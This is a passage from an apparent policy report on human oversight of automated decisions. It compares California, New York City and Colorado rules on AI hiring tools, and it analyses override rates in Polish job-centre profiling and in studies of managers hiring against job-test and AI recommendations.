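Employment lawyers quickly noticed that an employer can avoid California's duties altogether. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, describes a "human involvement" exception that lets organisations use these tools without "burdensome compliance activities", as long as a person is sufficiently involved. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* calls it a carve-out that brings the state closer to the GDPR. Proskauer, another law firm, gives similar advice about Colorado, telling employers to consider whether to change how they use their tools so that the tools do not "materially influence" decisions.

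This advice is not improper. If the retailer has someone properly read all 740 low-scoring applications, the rules will arguably have helped applicants more than a notice would have. British employers face a similar choice between reviewing everyone and providing safeguards.

The strength of the incentive depends on the decision. In hiring, an employer covered by the exception for tools that assess ability mainly has to provide notices and explanations, which is probably less work for the retailer than spending 62 hours reading 740 applications. An employer that thinks it qualifies for the exception may therefore accept that the rules apply. Dismissals have no such exception, so the employer must offer an opt-out or an appeal. There are usually far fewer dismissals than rejected applicants, and a manager can review each one beforehand. Adding a reviewer therefore takes the least work for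 dismissals, where careful review also matters most.

The weak point is that the employer judges its own reviewers, which many of the employers in the UK regulator's review probably got wrong.

### New York City's test of weight

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, leaves employers to decide for themselves whether it applies to them. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

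The city's rules define the phrase by the weight of the output. The law applies if the employer:

- relies solely on the output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision

An employer that weights the score at 40%, an interview at 30% and a work sample at 30% is covered. It is no longer covered if it lowers the score's weight to 33% and raises the work sample's to 37%, although few applicants would notice the difference. Most recruiters don't assign explicit percentages, so an outsider has little to check.

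The third route applies when software output overrides a person's judgment. For example, the law applies if a recruiter wants to interview someone but company policy blocks the interview because of a low score. If the recruiter looks at the score first and never forms a separate opinion, there is no human judgment to override, so the law would apply only under one of the other two routes.

Very few employers have declared themselves covered. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with published audit reports and 13 with notices for applicants. Both figures are under 5%, but the other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might be ignoring the law, or might have decided that its recruiters give the score too little weight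 for the law to apply. The paper calls this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is true.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) suggests that at least some of the silence is non-compliance. The city department that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, which casts doubt on how closely the department had looked.

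California will probably have the same difficulty from January. If few employers send notices, it could be because most have good reviewers or because they believe they do.

### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

Colorado's approach puts more of the burden on employers. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never implemented it. In May 2026 it replaced that law with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains. The new law applies to organisations of any size. It covers technology that makes, guides or assists an important decision about a person if the output "materially influences" that decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) complained that this threshold is much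 lower than California's.

The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the central provision. If software produces a score, rank or recommendation about someone, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker:

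- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the expertise to carry out that review

The employer can also point to a decision that was "not consistent with the ADMT output" (ADMT is the law's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology). This is the only one of these American rules that explicitly treats an override as evidence. It does not specify how many overrides an employer needs, and it is unclear from the quoted words whether overrides in other people's cases count. If only the disputed decision counts, the provision would help the retailer mainly when a recruiter rejected someone the software had recommended, which was rare because nearly all its rejected applicants had low scores.

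In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on the ranked list.

Earlier versions handled agreement between the software and the reviewer differently. Under the August draft in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the presumption applied only if the output was consistent with the final decision. Crenshaw (2026) objected to the same condition in the October draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw argued that the condition "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it",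 because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw also thought the condition removed the incentive to conduct human review.

The first point is sound but limited. Agreement alone is poor evidence of influence, because if the software and a recruiter working independently are each right about 95 of 100 applicants, they must agree on at least 90. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer is the one that knows what its recruiter read. The second point is weaker, since the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the review was genuine.

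Crenshaw asked the Attorney General to delete the condition and use factors such as authority and independent review as the test. Judging by the wording Staney quotes, the condition is gone but the presumption remains, and it now applies even when the recruiter disagreed with the software, so the employer has to prove the disagreement. Privacy and consumer groups pushed in the opposite direction from the Chamber, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified for stronger rules.

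The three approaches can give different results for the same recruiter. In the last three rows below, the recruiter understands the score and has full authority.

| What the recruiter does | Do California's rules apply? | Does New York City's law apply? | Does Colorado's law apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects everyone below the cut-off without opening an application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads every application but gives the score the most weight | No | Yes | Yes |
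| Reads every application and weighs the score equally with two other criteria | No | No | Probably |
| Reads every application, sees the score and decides on other grounds | No | No | Presumed, but the employer can rebut it |

The entry for equal weights in Colorado relies on the August draft. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes a model notice telling an unsuccessful candidate that a software score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. The department evidently thought the law could apply to such a process.

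When the law applies, the employer must explain the software's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days. An applicant can also ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days. The statute requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and Staney reports that under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" in the review. This should stop an employer from having a second program check the first, with a person approving the result.

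None of this will have much force on 1 January. According to Staney, the rules are adopted but not yet final, and only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Employers get 60 days to fix a violation. A court order in a challenge by Elon Musk's xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

California also has a separate law on firing and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first "No Robo Bosses" bill in October 2025 but signed a new version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored the bill. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

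Under California's No Robo Bosses Act, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews or the personnel file. The employer must also give the employee written notice of this reliance, a description of the data the system used and a human contact who can explain the decision. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) takes these details from CNBC's report.

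SB 947 closes part of the gap left by the privacy regulations. Those regulations don't apply when a manager properly reviews a dismissal, even if the software's output was the main reason for it. SB 947 still requires the employer to give the employee a notice and an explanation in that case.

Corroboration is an odd standard for a reviewer, though, because it directs the manager to look for support for the software's conclusion, and a thick personnel file will usually contain something negative. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker for low productivity, and the manager finds two old complaints about lateness. The complaints may seem to corroborate the dismissal, but they do not show whether the productivity figure was right. Employment Practices Solutions describes the duty as independent verification, which is stricter, and courts may have to decide how much the difference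 matters.

The law does not cover hiring, so it would not help the retailer's 740 applicants. Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new laws a "breakthrough moment" but said there was much more to be done.

### What an employer could show

None of these rules is known to set a minimum override rate. California's regulations and New York City's law do not mention one, and Colorado's rules treat a departure as evidence but give no number. The published descriptions of SB 947 cover only how the reviewer checks a decision.

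Employers therefore need other records, and they can use California's three conditions to choose them. For the first condition, the retailer could keep the explanation it gave the recruiter of the score and its known limits. A course attendance certificate is less useful because it does not show what the recruiter learned about this particular score.

For the second, it could log which applications the recruiter opened and for how long, and record a short reason for each rejection. A reason such as "no experience of managing staff" shows more than "low score". Timing also matters, because a reason written after the recruiter has seen the score may only justify following it. Colorado's August draft let an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the output, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026).

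These logs can also hurt an employer by showing that its recruiter spent only fifteen seconds on each application. Keeping no logs would avoid this, but it would leave a Colorado employer with little evidence to rebut the presumption. Employers there must also keep compliance records for at least three years, according to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026). California's regulations have no similar presumption, so keeping no logs may be safer there.

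Overrides are unusually good evidence for the third condition. If the recruiter moved an applicant with a score of 45 to the interview list and the applicant was interviewed, the recruiter had real authority. A job description is weaker evidence because the authority it describes may not exist in practice. Even one or two such overrides would be useful, though they would be very little help in judging whether the recruiter gave the other applicants any thought.

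## Job centre staff in Poland who rarely changed the algorithm's result

Polish job centres are a public employment service rather than an employer, and their staff were deciding what help unemployed people could get. The case is useful for judging employers because the ministry in charge counted how often staff changed the algorithm's result. Uber gave the Amsterdam court no such count, and the UK regulator's recruitment report does not include one.

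### How the system sorted people

Between May 2014 and June 2019, job centres had to place each unemployed person in one of three "profiles of assistance". Software recommended a profile, and an employee called a client counsellor reviewed the recommendation and made the final choice.

The software used 24 questions. It took the answers to eight of them, such as age, sex and education, from existing records. The counsellor chose the other sixteen answers from fixed lists during an interview. According to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), the software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, with more points if the person seemed harder to employ. It added up the points under two headings, how far the person was from finding work and how willing they seemed to take it up. It then multiplied the totals by coefficients and compared the result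 with fixed cut-offs.

The shares in this table are for October 2015 and come from Łukasiewicz, in *Profilowanie bezrobotnych*.

| Profile | Intended for | Share of profiled people | Help available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | People actively looking for work | 1.9% | Job placement, and some other services if justified |
| II | People who need support | 67.2% | Almost everything, including training and subsidised work |
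| III | People far from the labour market | 30.9% | Special programmes and outsourced services, which were hardly available |

Profile III had the most serious consequences because it closed off nearly all the regular help, and the person could not appeal.

According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the ministry set the cut-offs to divide the unemployed 20–60–20 between the three profiles, rather than basing them on any estimate of people's chances of finding work. It later changed the target to 15–70–15, which it estimated would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people.

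### The recorded share of changed profiles

The override rate usually cited is 0.58% of all profiling cases, or about one in 172. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the University of Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports this figure and adds that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Its source is a 2015 letter from the ministry to job centre directors.

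They do not state which months the figure covers. A later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), lists in its references a letter to directors dated 4 September 2015. If this is the same letter, the figure covers at most about the first fifteen months of a system that ran for five years. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* similarly reports that early statistics showed overrides in just under one in 100 cases.

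Citing the 2022 article, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report only that staff corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. They do not explain why this differs from the 0.58% figure. The rate may have risen after the first year, or the two figures may come from different counts. Either way, 0.58% is best treated as an early figure, not the rate for the system's whole life.

In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If 100 counsellors had each profiled 234 people, an override rate of 0.58% would mean about 136 changes. Only 49% of counsellors had made any changes, so those 49 would have made fewer than three each on average. Counsellors could therefore change profiles in practice, but even those who did so changed very few.

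There are reasons to doubt that the software was right often enough to justify so few changes, though nobody seems to have measured its accuracy. More than one person in ten stood to get a different profile simply because the ministry preferred a different split. A counsellor assessing these borderline cases independently would probably have disagreed with the software more often than once in 172 cases.

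Poland's Supreme Audit Office also found that, in most of the job centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the interview questions, and the suggested answers were open to different interpretations. According to Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, the auditors thought this could lead to people being given the wrong profile.

### Why counsellors left the result alone

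Counsellors had to type a justification only when they disagreed with the software. Writing it took time, and the ministry might check it. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that the counsellor "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska consider the written justification one reason for the low rate of changes. AlgorithmWatch mentions lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

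In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about twenty seconds for each of the sixteen questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed office was processing 60 to 70 people a day. With so little time, counsellors could hardly form their own view of someone's prospects, let alone justify it in writing.

Approving a wrong result, by contrast, seldom caused the counsellor any trouble. The unemployed person had no right of appeal and often did not know there was anything to appeal against. One man told the researchers that his counsellor had just started asking questions, and that he had no idea which profile he had. Almost none of the unemployed people in Łukasiewicz's survey could remember theirs. Approving was therefore the safer choice even for a counsellor who doubted the result. The EU now requires protection from reprisals for people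 who override platforms' systems. Similar protection for counsellors would remove only some of the reasons not to override, because they would still have to do the extra writing.

Some results also suited the staff. Counsellors might see people in profile II as often as once a week, but people in profile III only twice a year. One counsellor called this a big plus, because "I don't have to take care of them". She added that it gave her more time for people she could help. If many counsellors felt the same way, they had less reason to move someone out of profile III than into it.

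The ministry's handbook may have had the same effect. It allowed staff to change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers, and it presented the unemployed as people who might lie to get services. A counsellor following this advice would override the software mainly out of suspicion. The published figure of 0.58% does not separate changes that gave people access to more help from changes that took it away, so it cannot be counted as corrections in favour of the unemployed.

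Staff can have a low override rate without automation bias. In their 2022 article, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe staff who were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. Staff who trust the software too much would have the same override rate, but they may improve after seeing examples of its mistakes. Those examples will teach nothing new to someone who already distrusts the software but is afraid to disagree with it.

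Flaszyńska puts more of the blame on how the ministry prepared the staff. She thinks the training did not make it clear enough that the tool was meant to help counsellors assess people, not replace their judgement. She notes that staff complained that a profile prevented them from helping someone, although they had assigned the profile themselves and could have changed it. Many apparently treated profiling as a bureaucratic duty. Her criticism is partly fair, but Niklas writes in *Profiling the unemployed* that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Better training would not have reduced the justification required for a change or given counsellors more time for the interview.

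### Influence that the override log missed

Counsellors could also affect the result before the software calculated it. The interview questions sounded open-ended, and the ministry advised staff not to show people the list of possible answers. The counsellor listened to the reply and ticked the listed answer that seemed closest.

Sometimes the form had no suitable answer. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and its 22 answers included neither homelessness nor a criminal record. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for a homeless person she ticked "too much competition" if the only problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was personal hygiene. Other counsellors asked further questions until they found a difficulty that was on the list. Counsellors also had to interpret conditional replies.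 For example, they had to decide whether someone who would commute three hours a day, but only for good pay, counted as ready to commute.

Counsellors could change the profile through their choice of answers, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are reviewing the software's recommendation. They may only be interpreting a reply by ticking the closest answer, without thinking about the score. But a counsellor who picks an answer in order to get profile II is overruling the software in advance.

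Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur write that caseworkers sometimes influenced the results through the data they entered, and the 2022 article refers to "invisible discretionary practices" for working around the system without openly correcting it. Niklas reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. Staff could do this without knowing the full formula. According to the handbook, for example, every answer to a question about improving one's chances of work indicated a good attitude, except not being prepared to do anything.

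Nobody has published a count of how often counsellors chose answers to get a particular profile, but the practice could make the override rate misleadingly low. Suppose counsellors profile 1,000 people. For 40 of them, they choose answers that they know will produce profile II instead of profile III, and they formally change the result for another six. The recorded override rate is 0.6%, although staff departed from what the software would have recommended in 46 cases, or 4.6%. The 40 hidden departures appear in the log as agreements.

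A low override rate can therefore reflect quiet resistance as well as deference. Such resistance did not necessarily help the unemployed. Counsellors described one strategy of placing homeless people in profile III whatever their score, which cut them off from most help. The researchers do not specify whether staff did this through the answers or by changing the profile openly. If they used the answers, the record would show an ordinary automated classification, and neither the person nor a court could tell that a counsellor had decided the matter.

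An organisation could hardly use such influence to show that its reviews were significant, either, because it would have to argue that its staff regularly entered inaccurate answers. Those answers would also spoil any later check of the software's accuracy, since the recommendations would partly reflect what the staff wanted.

The same thing can happen in hiring when one person both supplies the input and reviews the output. If software combines an interviewer's ratings on five scales, an interviewer who likes a candidate can raise a rating from 3 to 4 and then agree with the recommendation. An employer could look for ratings that interviewers edited after seeing a provisional score, or for an unusual number of candidates just above the cut-off.

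An unusual number of scores near a cut-off would not prove that staff were responsible, because unemployed people may have chosen their answers to get a particular profile. In Poland the questionnaire began to circulate online, and job centre staff told Łukasiewicz that unemployed people knew very well which answers led to which profile. Flaszyńska writes that some aimed for profile III so that the job centre would lose interest in them.

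### What the job centres thought and how profiling ended

The ministry surveyed the job centres in spring 2016, and 327 replied. Flaszyńska reports that 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and another 21.4% found it hard to say whether it was useful. Most (80.1%) wanted changes to the rules, and 87.8% thought the law assigned the wrong kinds of help to the profiles.

Later accounts have made the first result sound stronger. AlgorithmWatch writes that 44% of job centres found profiling useless in their daily work, and GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) attributes the 44% to staff. The ministry surveyed offices, not counsellors, and asked about directing help. Roughly a third of the offices presumably did find profiling useful for this.

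The survey still makes it hard to read the low override rate as a sign of confidence in the system. But the complaints about the kinds of help are weaker evidence that staff thought the classifications were wrong, because a counsellor could agree that someone was far from the labour market and object only to the lack of help for people in that position.

The system ended because of a court ruling unrelated to overrides. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled on 6 June 2018 that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have specified which personal data the system could use. Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June.

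In January 2020 Flaszyńska asked all 340 job centres whether they could still identify people who were far from the labour market. All 317 that replied said they could. They were judging their own work, so their answers are not strong evidence that they did it well. One office had invented its own letters for the old profiles, with A for profile I, B and C for profile II, and D for profile III.

### Working conditions that raise or lower overrides

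Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research on human oversight focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on automated systems. She adds four types of factors from the reviewer's surroundings: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence includes examples of each.

The policy was contradictory because the ministry wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions but left the final decision to individual counsellors. An employer creates a similar contradiction if it buys software to make hiring more consistent and then expects recruiters to depart from its results. Reviewers in that position are likely to override more often if managers tell them clearly whether consistency or their own judgement comes first.

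Caseloads and supervisors are organisational factors that varied between offices. Niklas found that many clerks left the decision to the computer, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis. The national rate may therefore combine offices where nobody ever changed a profile with offices where changes were fairly common. To find out whether its staff were really reviewing the results, the ministry would have needed figures for each office.

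Flaszyńska writes that job centre staff generally had no preparation for working with difficult clients. Those without interview training concentrated on reading out the questions and could not react when someone misunderstood one. A counsellor who does not notice a misunderstanding has no reason to question the resulting profile.

The technology is probably the easiest of the four factors to change. The ministry could have removed the warning and asked counsellors for a short reason both when they accepted a profile and when they changed it. This would probably have raised the override rate, though some of the additional changes might have been careless. The Polish case cannot show how much each factor contributed, because the counsellors faced short interviews, heavy caseloads and the warning together.

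Other countries' employment services may not have a comparable override rate. Flaszyńska lists Bulgaria, Finland, Ireland and Sweden among the countries that combine statistical profiling with a caseworker's assessment. If that assessment is already part of the classification, the caseworker can influence the outcome without overriding anything.

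## Managers who hired against job-test recommendations

The Polish figures do not show whether counsellors were right when they changed a profile. Employers can check their own overrides more easily, because they can see how long the people they hire stay and how well they work. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) uses such records to study managers who hired against the results of a job test. Its data run to about 2013, and the test was an online questionnaire, not software that reads CVs or conducts interviews. The study is still probably the most direct field evidence on the quality of overrides in hiring.

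### The firms and the test

The data came from an unnamed company that sells the job test. Fifteen of its client firms used the test to fill the same kind of low-skilled service job. Hoffman and colleagues could not reveal the job, but they compared it to data entry, call-centre work and marking standardised tests. Each employee worked alone on essentially one task.

Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes answering questions about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm based on earlier workers' answers and job performance then rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (lowest). It rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. HR managers saw the colour but not the personality or reasoning results behind it. The firms encouraged them to consider the colour alongside the CV and interview, and generally let them hire whomever they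 preferred. The colour was therefore a recommendation that the HR manager reviewed, although at one firm another manager made the final decision.

The study mainly measures the quality of a hire by how long the person stayed. This is reasonable for these firms because they paid for several weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. Among those who had left, workers rated green had stayed 122 days on average, those rated yellow 110 and those rated red 92.

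The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could estimate its effect. If one call centre starts testing in March and another in September, hiring at the second between those months shows what might have happened at the first without the test. Using about 266,000 hires, two thirds of them from before testing, they estimated that the test lengthened tenure by about 26% and raised the share of hires who stayed at least a year by 7.5 percentage points.

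This estimate would be too high if firms had introduced the test first where turnover was already improving. The economists found no link between when a location introduced the test and the earlier level or trend of its workers' tenure. But all fifteen firms had chosen to buy the test, and firms less interested in it might have gained less.

### How the exception rate works

An exception occurs when a manager hires a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool goes unhired. A pool is everyone whom one manager is considering at one location in one month. The formula counts each such pair:

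exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens not hired + yellows not hired)] ÷ maximum possible exceptions

The maximum is the number of exceptions the manager would have made by filling the same vacancies with reds first, then yellows, then greens.

Suppose a manager has 10 green and 10 yellow applicants and hires 4 greens and 2 yellows. The manager chose each of the 2 yellows over the 6 remaining greens, which makes 12 exceptions. Hiring six yellows and no greens would have made 60 exceptions, the most possible with six hires. The exception rate is therefore 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. Hiring six applicants at random would give a rate of about 37% on average, so this manager followed the test to some extent.

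Unlike a simple override rate, the exception rate accounts for the number of vacancies and the mix of colours among applicants. A manager whose applicants are all green cannot make an exception, and neither can one who has to hire everybody. But the rate doesn't measure how many greens a manager passed over. A manager who fills a single vacancy with a yellow scores 100% whether one green applied or a hundred did. Hoffman and colleagues tried several other definitions, including one that compares managers with random hiring, and got similar results.

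### Tenure and exceptions

Across nearly 3,700 pools, managers made an average of 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Some made consistently more than others, with a standard deviation between managers of about 10 percentage points.

The managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed for about 6% less time. This estimate compares managers at the same location and adjusts for the number of applicants, the share hired and the mix of colour ratings.

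The test also helped less at locations where managers made more exceptions. It lengthened tenure by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate. Converting the regression results into percentages gives a gain of about 10% where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average and about 46% where it was one standard deviation below. One sentence in the working paper reverses this comparison, which contradicts the paper's own results.

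Managers who followed the test's recommendations might still appear to have made exceptions, because the data do not include job offers. If the manager in the example had offered jobs to all ten greens and six had declined, the recorded rate would still be 20%. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many greens as hires, which cover 84% of hires, and the result held. This restriction makes false exceptions less likely but does not rule them out, since the pool in the example has enough greens to be included.

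A manager may also have good reason to pass over the greens in an unusually weak month. The economists reduced this problem by averaging each manager's rate over all of that manager's pools, which numbered 18 on average.

Another possibility is that managers knowingly chose people who would leave sooner but work faster. Six firms recorded output per hour, covering about a quarter of all hires. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but a very small benefit. Tenure and hourly output leave out much of what an employer might value, such as reliability or a good manner with customers.

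### Private knowledge, bias and error

A manager may override a test because of something it cannot measure. An applicant with a yellow rating might stay remarkably calm when the interviewer plays an angry caller. But a manager may also favour someone who shares a hobby, or may trust a first impression too much. Hoffman and colleagues describe the manager's reasons with a simple formula:

*U* = (1 − *k*) × *a* + *k* × *b*

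*U* is how much the manager wants to hire the applicant, *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, and *b* is everything else that attracts the manager, including mistaken impressions. The weight *k* runs from 0 to 1. A manager with a *k* of 0 hires a yellow over a green only when private information suggests that the yellow is the better worker, so more exceptions should mean better hires. A higher *k* also produces more exceptions, but worse hires. Since tenure fell as exceptions rose, the economists conclude that managers often overrode the test because of bias or error, not only better information.

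The data cannot separate bias from error, and they do not include applicants' race, sex or age. An employee of the testing company told the economists that recruiters always had targets for filling places, which may explain some exceptions. A recruiter who needs twenty people by 1 March may choose an applicant rated yellow who can start on time over one rated green who can't.

The finding is also an average, so it does not show that every exception was a mistake. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of the good ones. They also say that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

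Managers who made a fifth of all possible exceptions evidently had real authority. An employer could cite a figure like this as evidence of significant human intervention under the legal test that Todolí Signes proposes, even though frequent exceptions were associated with worse hires. The legal test concerns who makes the decision rather than how good it is, so this is not a flaw in the test. But an employer cannot use its override rate to show that its reviewers protect applicants from mistakes.

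A firm that responds to this study by forbidding exceptions may get longer tenure, but its hiring decisions would then be close to solely automated. The economists also suggest giving managers more feedback on how their hires turned out, or tying managers' pay more closely to performance. Feedback seems better for European employers, because it may reduce bad overrides while leaving managers free to make good ones.

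In *The Hiring Revolution*, a 2026 interview published by the economic consultancy Analysis Group, Hoffman says that overrides "may not always add value" and that the pattern was "not uniform across all managers". As with the Polish job centres, an overall average can hide such differences, so it may not reveal a manager whose exceptions are consistently good. Hoffman does not want algorithms to replace human decisions entirely, and thinks firms should "actively guide human judgment" when they use these tools.

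### Rejected applicants' unseen outcomes

To know whether an exception was right, an employer would have to compare the yellow-rated applicant it hired with the green-rated one it turned away. It can see how long the first stays in the job, but not how long the second would have stayed. Economists call this the selective labels problem, because the employer's choices determine whose results it sees.

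The gap affects some overrides more than others. If the retailer's recruiter moves an applicant with a score of 45 to the interview list and the retailer hires that person, it can later see how they perform, but it can't see how someone with a score of 90 would have performed if the recruiter rejects them. The retailer also can't count how many of the 740 applicants below the cut-off the recruiter should have moved to the interview list, because it will never know how they would have done as supervisors.

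Hoffman and colleagues partly got around this problem by looking at greens whom a manager passed over one month but who were hired there in a later month. These greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired before them from the same pool, although this difference was too uncertain to mean much on its own. The results were clearer for reds. Greens and yellows who were passed over for a red and hired later stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red. But applicants who are hired later may be better or keener than those who are never hired, which would exaggerate the managers' mistakes.

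Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, addressed the problem in three ways, using data on who got first-round interviews for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company. They asked whether an algorithm would have picked people whom the company was more likely to hire.

They first looked at applicants who were interviewed. Those whom the algorithms scored highly were much more likely to get the job, while the human screeners' preferences had almost no relation to the outcome. They then estimated the outcomes of applicants who were not interviewed, using the results of interviewed applicants with similar characteristics. This method works only if screeners did not act on important information missing from the data, which is plausible because they saw little beyond the CV and never met the applicants. By this estimate, the company would have hired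 32% of the people a standard algorithm chose, compared with 10% of those its screeners chose.

The third method compared strict and lenient screeners, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. If strict screeners were using good judgement, the few people they let through should have done better than those whom lenient screeners let through, but they did no better.

Li and colleagues simulated the algorithms' choices, so their study does not measure overrides of a tool in use. They also used the company's own hiring decisions as their main outcome measure, and those decisions may reflect the company's prejudices.

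A second algorithm in the study favours applicants it is less certain about, so that the company learns about people it would otherwise never interview. Its estimated hiring rate was 27%, a little below the standard algorithm's. But 24.3% of the people it chose were Black or Hispanic, compared with 4.2% for the standard algorithm and 9.4% for the human screeners. A recruiter who takes a chance on an unfamiliar applicant may also help the company learn, even if that hire turns out badly. An employer that judges overrides only by their average result would miss this benefit.

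### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the exception-rate analysis for a current AI hiring tool and followed the hires into their jobs. One obstacle is access to data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines recommendations from the assessment company pymetrics, but without information on how employers' hiring managers used them. Most recent field studies compare people's judgement with an algorithm's, or test whether people choose better with an algorithm's help.

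Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had professional recruiters and a widely used AI tool score the same 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs. The recruiters did not know that the AI was also scoring the interviews. About a year later, the researchers checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles to see who had a new job or role. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers analyzed both scores together, the recruiters' score added less than one point.

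This suggests that recruiters who saw the AI score and overrode it would have gained very little on average, at least by this measure. The measure is crude, though, because people change jobs for many reasons, and the two scores together explained only about 2% of the variation. The choice of scorer mattered more for who ranked highest, as men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. Overrides that followed the recruiters' rankings would therefore have put more men on the shortlist, with little sign that they were better candidates.

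In a field experiment on hiring microfinance loan officers, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (*Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring*, 2025) found that an algorithm was only "marginally more efficient" than managers.

Recruiters may do better when software gives them new information. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which an AI system interviewed some candidates and recruiters could read its report before choosing a shortlist. Candidates shortlisted this way passed a final human interview more often than those shortlisted from CVs alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one estimate and 20 in the other. The final interviewers did not know which group each candidate came from. Both estimates are very uncertain (standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points), and the comparison does not separate recruiters who followed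 the AI's ratings from those who went against them.

The closest recent evidence on departures from algorithmic recommendations comes from lending. In *The Value of Man in AI Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied loan officers who decided on small-business loans after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into figures. They added less when their interests differed from the lender's, when they distrusted algorithms or when they were tired. This fits the explanation Hoffman and colleagues gave for hiring, and it suggests that a recruiter's overrides are more likely to help after a proper interview than when the recruiter is tired and has only read scores.

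## Experiments with biased or faulty hiring recommendations

Company records rarely show whether a recommendation was wrong, or what the recruiter would have decided without it. In an experiment, researchers can choose which recommendations are faulty and give some participants no recommendation. They can then measure separately how often people follow the advice, how often they follow it when it is wrong, and what they choose on their own.

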